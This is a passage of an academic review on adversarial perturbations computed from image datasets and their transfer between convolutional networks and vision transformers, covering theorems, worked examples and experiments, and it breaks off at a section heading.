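# Adversarial directions derived from datasets, and their transfer between convolutional and transformer image classifiers

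## What a dataset-derived direction is, and what its transfer would show

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong label. An attacker usually computes a separate perturbation for each image from a trained network's response to it. An attacker can also use a whole dataset, by averaging the images in each class, finding the directions in which the images vary most, or combining a network's errors over thousands of images. The result is a dataset-derived direction, which is a fixed direction in the space of pixel values along which a small step causes errors on many images. The question is whether such directions cause errors in both main families of image classifier, convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs), and what that would show about the weaknesses they share.

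Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, to compute one faint pattern that would fool ResNet-152, a CNN. Adding it to 50,000 photographs not used in the computation changed the network's label for 84% of them. The first ViTs appeared four years later. If a ViT also misclassifies the altered photographs, the pattern may depend on something about photographs, or on something about ResNet-152 that the ViT shares. It is also possible that any busy pattern of that strength would have caused the errors.

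### How the two families process an image

A CNN passes an image through layers of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often three pixels by three. The network slides each filter over the image, multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath at every position, and writes the sum into a new map. The weights are the same at every position, so an edge that moves ten pixels to the left gives the same response ten pixels to the left (translation equivariance). Later layers filter these maps, and pooling steps shrink them by keeping one value for each small neighbourhood. An early unit therefore depends on a few pixels, and the region of the image that affects a unit grows only gradually with depth.

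A ViT cuts the image into square patches. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each patch by the same learned matrix to get a vector, adds a learned vector for the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In each layer, self-attention compares every vector with every other, turns the comparisons into weights, and updates each vector with a weighted sum drawn from all of them. A small network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the classifier computes the label from the class token.

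Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and stressed how little it assumes about images. A CNN has locality and translation equivariance built into every layer. A ViT's attention layers are global, and the network has to learn from scratch which patches are neighbours, so it needs more training data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. They matched or beat the ResNets only when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

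Two networks can thus reach similar accuracy in different ways, and Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that ResNets and ViTs do so to a good extent. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two layers group the same images together. The lower half of a ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, the upper half matched the next third, and the ViT's last third had little similarity to any of the ResNet's layers. Part of the reason is how much of the image the early layers draw on. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads, and in the lowest ViT layers some heads draw on nearby patches and others on the whole image. The most local heads produced features similar to the ResNet's early ones, and the similarity fell steadily for heads that drew on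 more distant patches.

*The Geometry of Self-supervised Learning Models and its Impact on Transfer Learning* (2022), however, compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT of about the same size, both trained without labels, and found that their representations start out very different and end up similar. Neither comparison settles whether adversarial directions transfer between the two architectures, because two networks can respond similarly to a photograph but differently once a faint pattern is added to it.

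There is also reason to expect some overlap, because the first step is linear in both families. A transformer multiplies each patch by one matrix, which amounts to applying a filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. A fixed pattern therefore enters either network as the same offset for every photograph. The later layers may treat that offset differently in the two families, as they often do with perturbations made for single images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed such perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a common iterative method. VGG-16, another CNN, mislabelled 57.9% of the altered images, while a standard ViT mislabelled 14.5%. Hwang, Chun and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use the success of attacks across networks to measure how alike two architectures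 are.

### Budgets, fooling rates and transfer

Any classifier errs if the image changes enough, so a test has to limit the change. Write δ for the perturbation, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. An L2 limit caps its total length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δₖ²). An L-infinity limit caps the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δₖ|. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed either an L2 length of 2,000 (the average ImageNet photograph has a length of about 50,000) or an L-infinity change of 10. The two limits allow different perturbations. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a pattern that changes every value by 10 meets the L-infinity limit but has an L2 length of about 3,880, nearly twice the L2 limit.

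The choice of budget also changes the pattern. Suppose the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) rises fastest along some direction v. To first order, the best step of size ε under an L2 budget is ε·v/‖v‖₂, which keeps the proportions of v. Under an L-infinity budget it is ε·sign(v), which pushes every value to the limit and keeps only the signs. One class average can therefore yield two different patterns, and a result for one need not hold for the other. Success at a large budget is also weak evidence of success at a small one. Wang and colleagues allow an L-infinity change of 16, and some of the attacks below need 25.5.

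Researchers measure success in several ways. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label the perturbation changes, so calculating it doesn't require true labels. Accuracy under perturbation is the share of perturbed images that the network labels correctly. Wang and colleagues' attack success rate is one minus that accuracy, so it can include images that the network misclassified before the perturbation, unless the experimenter removes them first.

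A perturbation transfers when it fools a network that was not used to make it. The network used to make it is the source, and the other is the target. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give "fooling rate" a second meaning: among altered images that fool the source, the share that also fool the target. Suppose both networks label 1,000 photographs correctly, and a weak pattern added to them fools the source on 100 and the target on 80 of those 100 and no others. The fooling rate on the target is 8% in the ordinary sense (80 of 1,000) and 80% in the survey's (80 of 100). From here on, the term has its ordinary sense. The survey's measure is undefined for a direction computed without a source network, since every network is then a target. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial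 Attacks* (2025) still lists a consistent and fair way of comparing transfer among the topics that need more research.

### Four grades of dependence on data

Directions differ in what goes into them, and four grades cover the cases.

Grade 1 is the pure data statistic, computed from images and labels with no trained network. A principal component of the images, a direction along which they vary strongly, is one example. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used another, the difference between class means. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and mean images m₊ and m₋, they shifted each image by

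δ = −ε · y · (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖₂

This moves the image a distance ε along the line from its own class's mean towards the other's. For an L-infinity budget they took the sign of each entry, and with more than two classes they worked with one pair at a time. The line is the same for every image, but the label y determines which way to move along it, so an attacker has to know the image's class.

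Grade 2 covers small models fitted to a few images. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) trained a small auto-encoder, a network that outputs an image, on at most 20 photographs from two classes. In the best version, the auto-encoder had to turn every photograph of a class into one chosen photograph of that class, which forced it to tell the classes apart. Perturbations made by attacking the auto-encoder lowered the average accuracy of eight ImageNet CNNs to 31% at an L-infinity budget of 25.5. Perturbations from a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images lowered it to 36%, so an attacker may need very little data. However, the paper made a new perturbation for every photograph rather than using a fixed direction, and its image-classification targets included no ViT.

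In grade 3 the direction comes from a source network's gradients, pooled over a dataset. The gradient of the loss with respect to an image gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, state the aim in one line. For a network f, a loss ℓ and images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, find the δ that

maximises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

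For small δ, each term is roughly ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + δ·gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at image i. The average is then largest when δ points along the mean of the gradients. Unlike the class-mean formula, this one contains a trained network f, and the rest of the argument depends on that difference.

Gradients from different classes can cancel when averaged, however. In a linear classifier with weights w and two balanced classes, the gradients point along −w for one class and along +w for the other, so their mean is close to zero even though w is the direction to attack. Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, avoid this by using one direction δ for all images but letting the size and sign of the step vary. They add τᵢδ to image i, where τᵢ may be positive, negative or zero within the budget. To a good approximation, the best direction is then the top principal component of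 the gradients, the unit vector δ with the largest average of (δ·gᵢ)². In the linear example, this is the direction of w. Their method is closer to Tramèr and colleagues' class-mean shift, in which the sign also depends on the image, than to a universal perturbation (UAP), which is more restrictive because it adds the same pattern to every image.

Grade 4 uses no dataset. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drew concentric circles, squares and rhombuses with an ordinary plotting library, tiled them, and replaced some of the photograph's fine detail with detail from the tiled pattern. They require an attack to be model-free, using neither the target nor a substitute network, and data-free, with no dependence on the training images. Their ten main targets were all CNNs, attacked with an L-infinity budget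 of 25.5. Some methods meet only half of this standard. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) computes patterns as a linear function of a network's weights, without using any training images. Because the weights were themselves learned from a dataset, such a pattern falls between pooled gradients and drawn shapes, and its success would not show that the dataset was unnecessary.

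### What follows if both families err

A class-mean direction is computed without any network, so it cannot carry over the quirks of one. If it fools both a CNN and a ViT, the explanation has to lie in something the two networks share. The obvious candidate is the data or the task itself. If the class means lie close together, a small step can cancel the difference between them, and a classifier that relies on that difference will then err. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) contains a related theorem, though it is not about fixed directions. Under the paper's model of how images are generated, two classifiers that seldom err have adversarial perturbations in common.

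CNNs and ViTs share more than their data, however. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku, 2019) recounts that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples and their transfer to the near-linearity of neural networks. According to the paper's 2018 version, the argument is that networks behave much like linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations align with their weights, and different networks learn similar functions. This explanation is compatible with the one based on shared data. Near-linearity would explain why one direction works on so many images, and the data would explain which direction it is. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to alter the training data and check whether the shared adversarial direction changes.

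Whether perturbations transfer depends on the models as well as the data, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with handwritten 3s and 7s. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use the product of these signs, but a quadratic model can, and theirs relied on it. Both models remained easy to fool, but by different perturbations, and neither perturbation transferred. On the unaltered digits, single-image perturbations had transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. A direction can therefore be present in the data and still matter to only one architecture. If a class-mean direction fooled CNNs but not ViTs, the most likely explanation would be that ViTs rely less on that statistic.

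The inference is weaker when class means and principal components achieve little and only pooled gradients work. A pattern made from pooled gradients may exploit features that both the source and target networks happened to learn. Those features may themselves be in the data, as non-robust features are (patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse), and transfer alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Testing transfer both ways helps. If patterns from CNNs fool ViTs but patterns from ViTs do not fool CNNs, the data cannot be the whole explanation, since both networks trained on them. Failed transfer is also hard to interpret. Choi and Farnia note that gradient-based UAPs transfer worse than single-image perturbations, and they attribute this partly to requiring one fixed pattern. A UAP that fails on a ViT might succeed as a direction if the step size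 could vary between images.

Patterns drawn without data, such as tiled circles, test whether the dataset matters. If tiled circles fool both families as often as a class mean or a pooled gradient does, at the same budget and on the same photographs, then the dataset was not needed, and the families share a weakness to strong regular texture. If the circles do half as well, only the other half of the effect can be attributed to the dataset. Random noise is too weak a control for this purpose. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison, at an L2 length of 2,000, noise fooled CaffeNet, an older CNN, on 10% of images, and their UAP fooled it on 85%. That gap shows that structure matters, but not that the structure has to come from photographs.

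## Theory: when one direction fools every accurate classifier

In the simplest case, a direction computed from class means alone fools every possible classifier. Suppose that two classes have mean images +μ and −μ, and that images scatter around both means in the same way. An attacker shifts every image of the positive class by −μ and every image of the negative class by +μ. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier of any architecture can do better than guessing. This is the class-mean shift from the previous section, with a step of half the distance between the means.

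However, photographs of cats and dogs differ in much more than their means, and an attacker's budget may be less than half the distance between those means. Each theorem below relaxes part of the simple case. An example with two numbers per image shows what happens when the budget is smaller.

### A worked example in two coordinates

Let the two class means be (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). Within each class, the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variances 1 and 0.01. The means are farther apart in the first coordinate, but that coordinate also varies much more within each class.

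The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Here the weights are (1, 20), so the classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + 20x₂ and is correct for 98.7% of points. Classifier A uses only the sign of x₁ and is correct for 84.1% of points, while classifier B uses only the sign of x₂ and is correct for 97.7%.

At the class mean (1, 0.2), the best classifier's score is 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5. An attack that steps along the weights lowers the score by √(1² + 20²) ≈ 20.02 per unit of length, so it reaches the boundary after a step of about 0.25. An attack along the mean difference reaches the boundary only at the origin, after a step of √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02, so by this measure the weights are about four times as strong a direction.

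Nearly all of the short step is in the second coordinate, though. It moves the point to about (0.99, −0.05), which B mislabels and A labels as before. The long step moves the point to (0, 0), which is on the boundary of all three classifiers. The table gives the accuracy over all points when the attacker moves each one against its own label.

| Step | Best linear classifier | A (first coordinate) | B (second coordinate) |
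|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.25 along the mean difference | 95% | 77% | 93% |
| 0.25 along the weights | 50% | 84% | 31% |
| 1.02 along the mean difference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.02 along the weights | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The strongest direction against one classifier can therefore transfer less well than a weaker one. An attacker using the best classifier as the source would follow its gradient and choose (1, 20). At a length of 1.02, that direction fools the source on every point but barely affects A, whereas the weaker mean difference reduces all three classifiers to guessing. The budget also matters, because A's boundary is a distance of 1 from the class mean, so no direction does A much harm at a budget of 0.25.

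### The mean-shift theorem

Tramèr and colleagues extend the argument to classifiers that transform the image before they classify it. They write the classifier as

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b

where φ turns the image into a list of features, and the sign of f(x) is the label. Any two-class neural network has this form, with φ standing for every layer but the last and w for the last layer's weights.

Let δ_φ be half the difference between the class means of the features. The attacker applies r, the class-mean shift in pixel space, without knowing anything about φ or w. The theorem's two conditions concern the last layer and the layers before it.

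The alignment condition requires w to point roughly along δ_φ. The cosine Δ = w·δ_φ / (‖w‖‖δ_φ‖) measures this alignment and must be much larger than the classifier's error rate.

Pseudo-linearity is the condition that the pixel shift r moves the features mainly along δ_φ. Split the movement of the features into two parts,

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α·δ_φ + β·δ_φ⊥

where δ_φ⊥ is perpendicular to δ_φ and has the same length. The condition is that the average of −yα is at least 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) times the average of |β|. If both conditions hold, the shifted images fool f with non-zero probability.

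The 1 in this formula is the size of α that brings the average score to zero. When the classes are equally common, the average of y·f(x) is w·δ_φ, which for an accurate classifier is also roughly the average distance of the score from zero. Moving the features by α·δ_φ changes the score by α times w·δ_φ, so an α of size 1, or half the distance between the feature means, is enough. The β term allows for sideways movement that pushes the score back up.

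The published factor (1 − Δ)/Δ is too small. A unit vector with cosine Δ to one axis can have a cosine of up to √(1 − Δ²) with a perpendicular axis, so the factor should be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ. For Δ = 0.55, the correction raises the factor from 0.82 to 1.52. The reasoning still works with the corrected factor, but a model that only just meets the published condition may fail the corrected one. The conclusion is also modest, because a "non-zero probability" could still mean a very low fooling rate.

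For a deep network, alignment means that the last layer separates the classes along the line joining their average features. This is natural for an accurate network, and every model that Tramèr and colleagues tested on handwritten 3s and 7s did it. Pseudo-linearity is harder to satisfy, because a fixed pixel pattern must shift the last-layer features in roughly the same way for every image. In both CNNs and ViTs, the pattern starts as a constant offset, but later layers can change it differently for each image. Many units output zero whenever their input is negative, so they pass the offset on for some images and not for others. In a ViT, the attention weights also change with the image. In the experiment with 3s and 7s, only the CNN failed this condition, and no transformer was tested.

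The theorem doesn't require two networks to have similar features, since each only has to meet the conditions with its own φ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters, using the same formula for f but without the offset b. Multiplying a network's features by an invertible matrix and adjusting the last layer's weights to compensate produces a new network that gives the same output for every image. A perturbation of the pixels therefore harms both networks equally, but one added directly to the features generally does not. If the matrix is a random rotation of 768 features, the feature perturbation is as likely to help the new network as to harm it, and the average size of its effect is about 3% of the harm to the original network.

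Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten ResNet-18 CNNs that differed only in their random seeds. Universal perturbations of the pixels succeeded about as often, or slightly less often, on networks not used to make them, while perturbations of the inner layers mostly failed to transfer. Differences between the inner layers of CNNs and ViTs therefore do not in themselves prevent a shared direction in pixel space. Transfer in pixel space depends on whether the two networks respond similarly to changes in the pixels.

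### Why the XOR example escapes

The altered 3s and 7s from the previous section, in which only the product of two central pixels' signs carries the extra signal, show how pseudo-linearity can fail. (The product works like the logical operation XOR, hence the name.) Suppose that within each class, each of these pixels is positive as often as negative. Each pixel then averages zero in both classes, so the class means do not differ at either pixel. The quadratic model has the product as a feature, which averages below zero for 3s and above zero for 7s. Its weights line up with this difference, so the alignment condition holds. But shifting an image along the difference between the class means does not change the two pixels or their product, and the model still uses that product.

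Tramèr and colleagues could still fool both the linear and the quadratic model at once, but only by adding the two models' perturbations together. So adversarial perturbations may not transfer even between two accurate models that are both vulnerable to them.

A class mean contains the average of each pixel but not how pixels vary together. Edges and textures are relations between neighbouring pixels, and much of their detail averages out over thousands of photographs. A deep network that relies on edges and textures may therefore not be fooled by a class-mean shift, for the same reason the quadratic model isn't. This could happen with either convolutional networks or transformers.

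### One direction against every linear separator

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, start from accuracy alone. They look for one direction that works against every linear classifier that labels a given dataset correctly, and they find it in the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest data point. Its weights are a weighted sum of the data points, w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any classifier with weights w and offset b that labels every point correctly,

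w·w* = Σ αᵢ · yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

The terms with b cancel, and yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive because the classifier classifies point i correctly. So every accurate linear classifier has weights with a positive component along w*, and a long enough step along −y·w* fools it on every data point. The proof holds for any training method.

This result is weak because it only requires the step to be "long enough". In the two-coordinate example, a step along (1, 20) reaches classifier A's boundary only after a length of about 20. The paper defines an adversarial direction without limiting the step's length, so (1, 20) would count as one for A. If w* has length 1, a step just longer than the maximum margin is enough for at least one data point, the one with the smallest score. The paper then asserts that a single step length works for every point and every separator. This does not follow, because a separator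 almost perpendicular to w* can need an arbitrarily long step.

The result also extends to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points each. The assumptions are that the data points have length at most R and the weights length at most B, that the two training procedures are independent, and that each classifier is confidently right on all but a fraction ρ of its sample. With high probability, one direction is then adversarial for both classifiers on at least

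(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points of each sample. With n = 50,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, that is about 75% of the points. The classifiers never shared a training image, so the common direction has to come from the distribution that both samples represent.

For neural networks, Charles and colleagues need a strong restriction. The network must have one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) and no negative weights in the output layer. The region that such a network labels −1 is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let v be the direction from an example labelled −1 to one labelled +1. If some point of the region could move along v forever without leaving it, convexity would allow the same for the −1 example. The +1 example lies on that example's path, so it would also be in the region, contradicting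 its label. Every point of the region must therefore leave it when moved far enough along v.

The argument holds for any such pair of examples, and also for class means. The mean of the −1 images lies inside the convex region, so if the network labels the mean of the +1 images correctly, the difference between the means is also an adversarial direction. This direction works only on images labelled −1, again assuming no limit on the length of the perturbation.

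Charles and colleagues construct a dataset on which the max-margin direction fools every accurate linear classifier but does not fool a ReLU network from this restricted family. The direction v for the ReLU networks does fool linear classifiers on the same data. Charles and colleagues suggest that directions transfer more easily to classifiers with simpler boundaries. If so, a direction computed from simple statistics may transfer poorly to any deep network. Their suggestion gives no reason to expect CNNs and ViTs to differ, unless one family has simpler boundaries.

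### A bound from disagreement

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* contains the only theorem here that applies directly to a deep CNN paired with a ViT, because it uses nothing about the two classifiers except how often they disagree. The theorem assumes that a generator produces each image from a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and that the generator is smooth. In a simple version of smoothness, moving the list by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. Let q be the share of images on which the two classifiers give different labels. The share of images for which a single perturbation of length η or less changes both labels is then at least

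1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2) − 2q

With η = 2L, the first two terms come to 0.83. Two classifiers that disagree on 2% of images then share a perturbation on at least 79% of images, and two that disagree on 20% share one on at least 43%. If they disagree on more than about 41%, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The length 2L is small compared with a typical image only if L is much smaller than √d.

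The proof uses the fact that, in a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that contains at least half of the probability. If the share of images labelled "cat", plus q, is at most one half, the images that neither classifier labels "cat" form such a set. Most images of cats therefore lie near an image that neither classifier labels "cat".

The perturbation can differ from image to image. The nearby image may also be one that the generator could have produced, in which case both classifiers may be right about its new label. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* concludes that if natural images came from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small perturbations would fool people too, on any classification task. If people are robust to small perturbations, natural images don't come from such a generator, and the theorem does not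 apply to them. The theorem makes it plausible that CNNs and ViTs share adversarial perturbations, but it cannot show that a class mean or a principal component is one of them.

### Trained networks and cluster means

Proving that a fixed direction fools non-linear networks with a short step requires assumptions about training. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves such a result for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. The data consist of k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a mean μⱼ of length √d, a label yⱼ of +1 or −1, and Gaussian noise around the mean with standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each coordinate. The means must be nearly perpendicular to one another.

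Training is by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training loss becomes low enough, the network's weights settle into a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum-margin solution. Frei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every network satisfying these conditions classifies new data well and is vulnerable along

z = η · Σ yⱼμⱼ

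where η is a scaling factor. Subtracting y·z from a test image changes the network's label for nearly all test images. If a fixed share of the clusters has each label, the length of z is at most of the order of √(d/k). When equally many clusters carry each label, the sum is proportional to the difference between the class means, so this is the class-mean shift again. It does not depend on the network's width or its starting weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion for nearly perpendicular training points, where one perturbation likewise applies to all the two-layer networks that gradient flow might reach.

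A classifier can avoid this weakness on the same data. Frei and colleagues also construct a two-layer network that is just as accurate but changes its label only after a perturbation longer than √d/8. It has one hidden unit for each cluster, active only for images from that cluster. Near any image, the output therefore depends on a single unit, and a perturbation has to counteract the full length of one cluster mean to change the label.

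For comparison, suppose a linear classifier's weights are the signed sum of all the cluster means, divided by d. Its score for a typical image has size about 1, and its weight vector has length √(k/d), so a step of length √(d/k) is enough to change the predicted label. The step changes the image's overlap with each cluster mean only a little, but the classifier adds up all k changes. Trained networks resemble this classifier in that each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training images, to which the clusters contribute comparable amounts.

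*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes gradient descent step by step on similar data with exactly perpendicular cluster means. Starting from small weights, each hidden unit converges to an average of cluster means, which leaves the network vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k). A network trained to predict the cluster instead of the two-way class learned the clusters separately, and the two-way classifier derived from it withstood perturbations of order √d. The second network had finer labels but the same kind of images. A shared direction can thus depend on the labels and the training method as well as the images, which makes it harder to explain transfer by the images alone.

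Photographs are far from meeting the assumptions. In the dimension of a 224 by 224 colour image, the exact condition in Frei and colleagues fails even for two clusters if σ = 1. It allows about 300 clusters if the means are exactly perpendicular and the noise in each coordinate is only 1/√d. Many vision tasks also have class means that lie close together, as Tramèr and colleagues note, which is hard to reconcile with cluster means that are nearly perpendicular and equal in length.

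### Attention layers

The closest result for attention is for a simplified transformer. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies transformers whose attention layers use raw comparisons between vectors, without the usual softmax that turns them into positive weights summing to 1. The transformer receives labelled examples and a new point, and has to label the point without changing its parameters. The two classes are Gaussians with opposite means and the same covariance Σ, as in the two-coordinate example.

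Once the examples are given, such a transformer's output is a linear function of the new point, so it must use the weights Σ⁻¹μ to reach the best accuracy on unperturbed data. In the example, these weights are (1, 20). On these data, the most accurate linear transformer and the most accurate ordinary linear classifier therefore have the same most vulnerable direction.

Kumano shows that the best weights against an attacker are instead (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the attacker's budget. At a budget of 0.2 in the example, τ is about 0.1 and the weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the classifier relies much less on the steady second coordinate. As the budget approaches 1.02, the direction of the weights approaches that of the mean difference, (1, 0.2). A deep enough linear transformer can learn these weights through adversarial training, which includes perturbed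 points in the training data, but standard training cannot produce them even with unlimited data.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small ViT with one softmax attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In its model of an image, one patch contains the class signal, a vector of length ‖μ‖ that depends on the class, and the other patches contain noise. If the attacker can change each patch by ‖μ‖ or more, every classifier errs on at least 25% of attacked images. With that budget, an attacker who knows only the image's label can subtract the signal, leaving nothing to tell the classes apart. This result applies to both CNNs and ViTs, but it assumes a budget large enough to erase the signal completely.

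With smaller budgets, adversarial training can make the small ViT robust, given enough data and a strong enough signal. At moderate budgets its attention weights stay nearly uniform, and it behaves like a linear model. Zhang and colleagues call robustness guarantees for general transformers an open problem.

None of these theorems proves that deep CNNs and ViTs trained on photographs share a fixed adversarial direction. The mean-shift theorem comes closest because its formula fits both families, but whether its conditions hold depends on the particular trained network and dataset. An experimenter could check them by shifting photographs along a class-mean difference and measuring how the last layer's features move in a ResNet and a ViT.

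## Experiments with directions computed from images and labels alone

Tramèr and colleagues ran the most complete test of a statistic computed only from the data. They took the 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and applied the class-mean shift with an L2 length of 4 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). Some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still read them easily. The team then tested four classifiers on the shifted images.

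| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images | Alignment of the last layer (Δ) | Direction preserved in the features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| CNN | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The shift reduced three of the classifiers to chance accuracy (about 50%) or below, but the CNN misclassified only 24% of the images.

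A length of 4 is a large step for this task. In a linear classifier the features are the pixels, so the mean-shift theorem's condition on the features holds only if the step covers at least half the distance between the class means. The linear model met this condition, so the step must have moved the average 3 at least to the midpoint between the means. A much shorter step can reach the boundary if it follows a network's own gradient. In a separate experiment on all ten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found that the average distance from the images to a fully connected network's boundary along that gradient was 1.64.

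The CNN's resistance seems to come from its earlier layers, which did not preserve the direction, since its last-layer weights were the best aligned of the four with the difference between the class means in feature space. The pixel shift moved the features too little along the line between those means, too far sideways, or both. One plausible reason is that the difference between an average 3 and an average 7 is smooth and blurred. A small filter that detects contrast between neighbouring pixels barely responds where this difference adds nearly the same amount to all of them. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can add up the difference across the whole image.

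The pattern was similar with all ten digits. The team chose a target class for each image and applied the L-infinity version of the shift with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the CNN, with the other models in between. This budget is very large, since it allows an L2 length of up to 8.4, twice that of the earlier step. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any MNIST image solid grey.

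The effect also occurs outside image classification. Tramèr and colleagues applied the same shift to a malware-detection dataset of Android apps, each described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changing fewer than ten features per app on average lowered accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a fully connected network.

### From class means to kernels

Bhagoji and colleagues tried shifting images along the difference of class means on both digits and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 targets were two ResNets and a simpler CNN. The shift was a baseline that needs no access to the target, and it did worse than their main method, which estimates the target's gradient by repeatedly querying the network. That is unsurprising, since the queries give information about the particular network under attack.

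Bhagoji and colleagues' main method also used a data statistic to save queries. Estimating the full gradient takes on the order of one query per pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. They cut this to between 200 and 800 queries, either by grouping pixels at random or by estimating the gradient only along principal components of the data. The single-step attacks still succeeded up to 90% of the time, about as often as attacks with the true gradient. Principal components can therefore describe a space that contains useful adversarial directions, but this attack still used the target's responses to choose a direction within that space.

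Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, got much stronger perturbations without querying or training any network. They relied on a theoretical result about extremely wide networks trained in very small steps. The output of such a network follows a formula,

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · Θ(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ. The kernel Θ measures how similar two images are, in a way that depends on the architecture but not on any trained weights. The coefficients cᵢ come from the labels and from the similarities among the training images. An attacker can therefore differentiate f and step against the correct label before anyone has trained the network.

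The class-mean shift is a special case. If Θ is the dot product of two images, the gradient of f is Σ cᵢxᵢ, which is the same for every image. Early in training, each cᵢ is proportional to the label yᵢ, so with classes of equal size the gradient points along the difference between the class means. As training continues, the coefficients correct for how much the images vary in each direction, and the gradient turns towards directions in which the images vary little. In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, it would turn from (1, 0.2) towards (1, 20).

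Tsilivis and Kempe tested their perturbations on wide two-layer networks trained on MNIST and on the cars and planes of CIFAR-10. The kernel's gradients stayed closely aligned with the networks' gradients throughout training. The kernel's perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as those computed from the trained networks, eventually to 0%. So for these networks, the training data and architecture almost completely determine the weak directions, and the random starting weights matter little.

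The kernel's prediction can also be split into a sum of features, one for each eigenvector of the table of similarities between training images. On images of cars and planes, the first five features looked much the same for seven kernels, both fully connected and convolutional. One seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. These leading features were mostly robust, and a network learns them first. Many of the later ones were non-robust.

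This is good evidence that data can give different architectures similar features, but weaker evidence of a shared adversarial direction, because the perturbations differ from image to image and the formula depends on the architecture. None of the kernels included attention. The formula holds for very wide networks trained slowly, and networks in practical use usually don't meet those conditions.

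### Directions in which the data hardly vary

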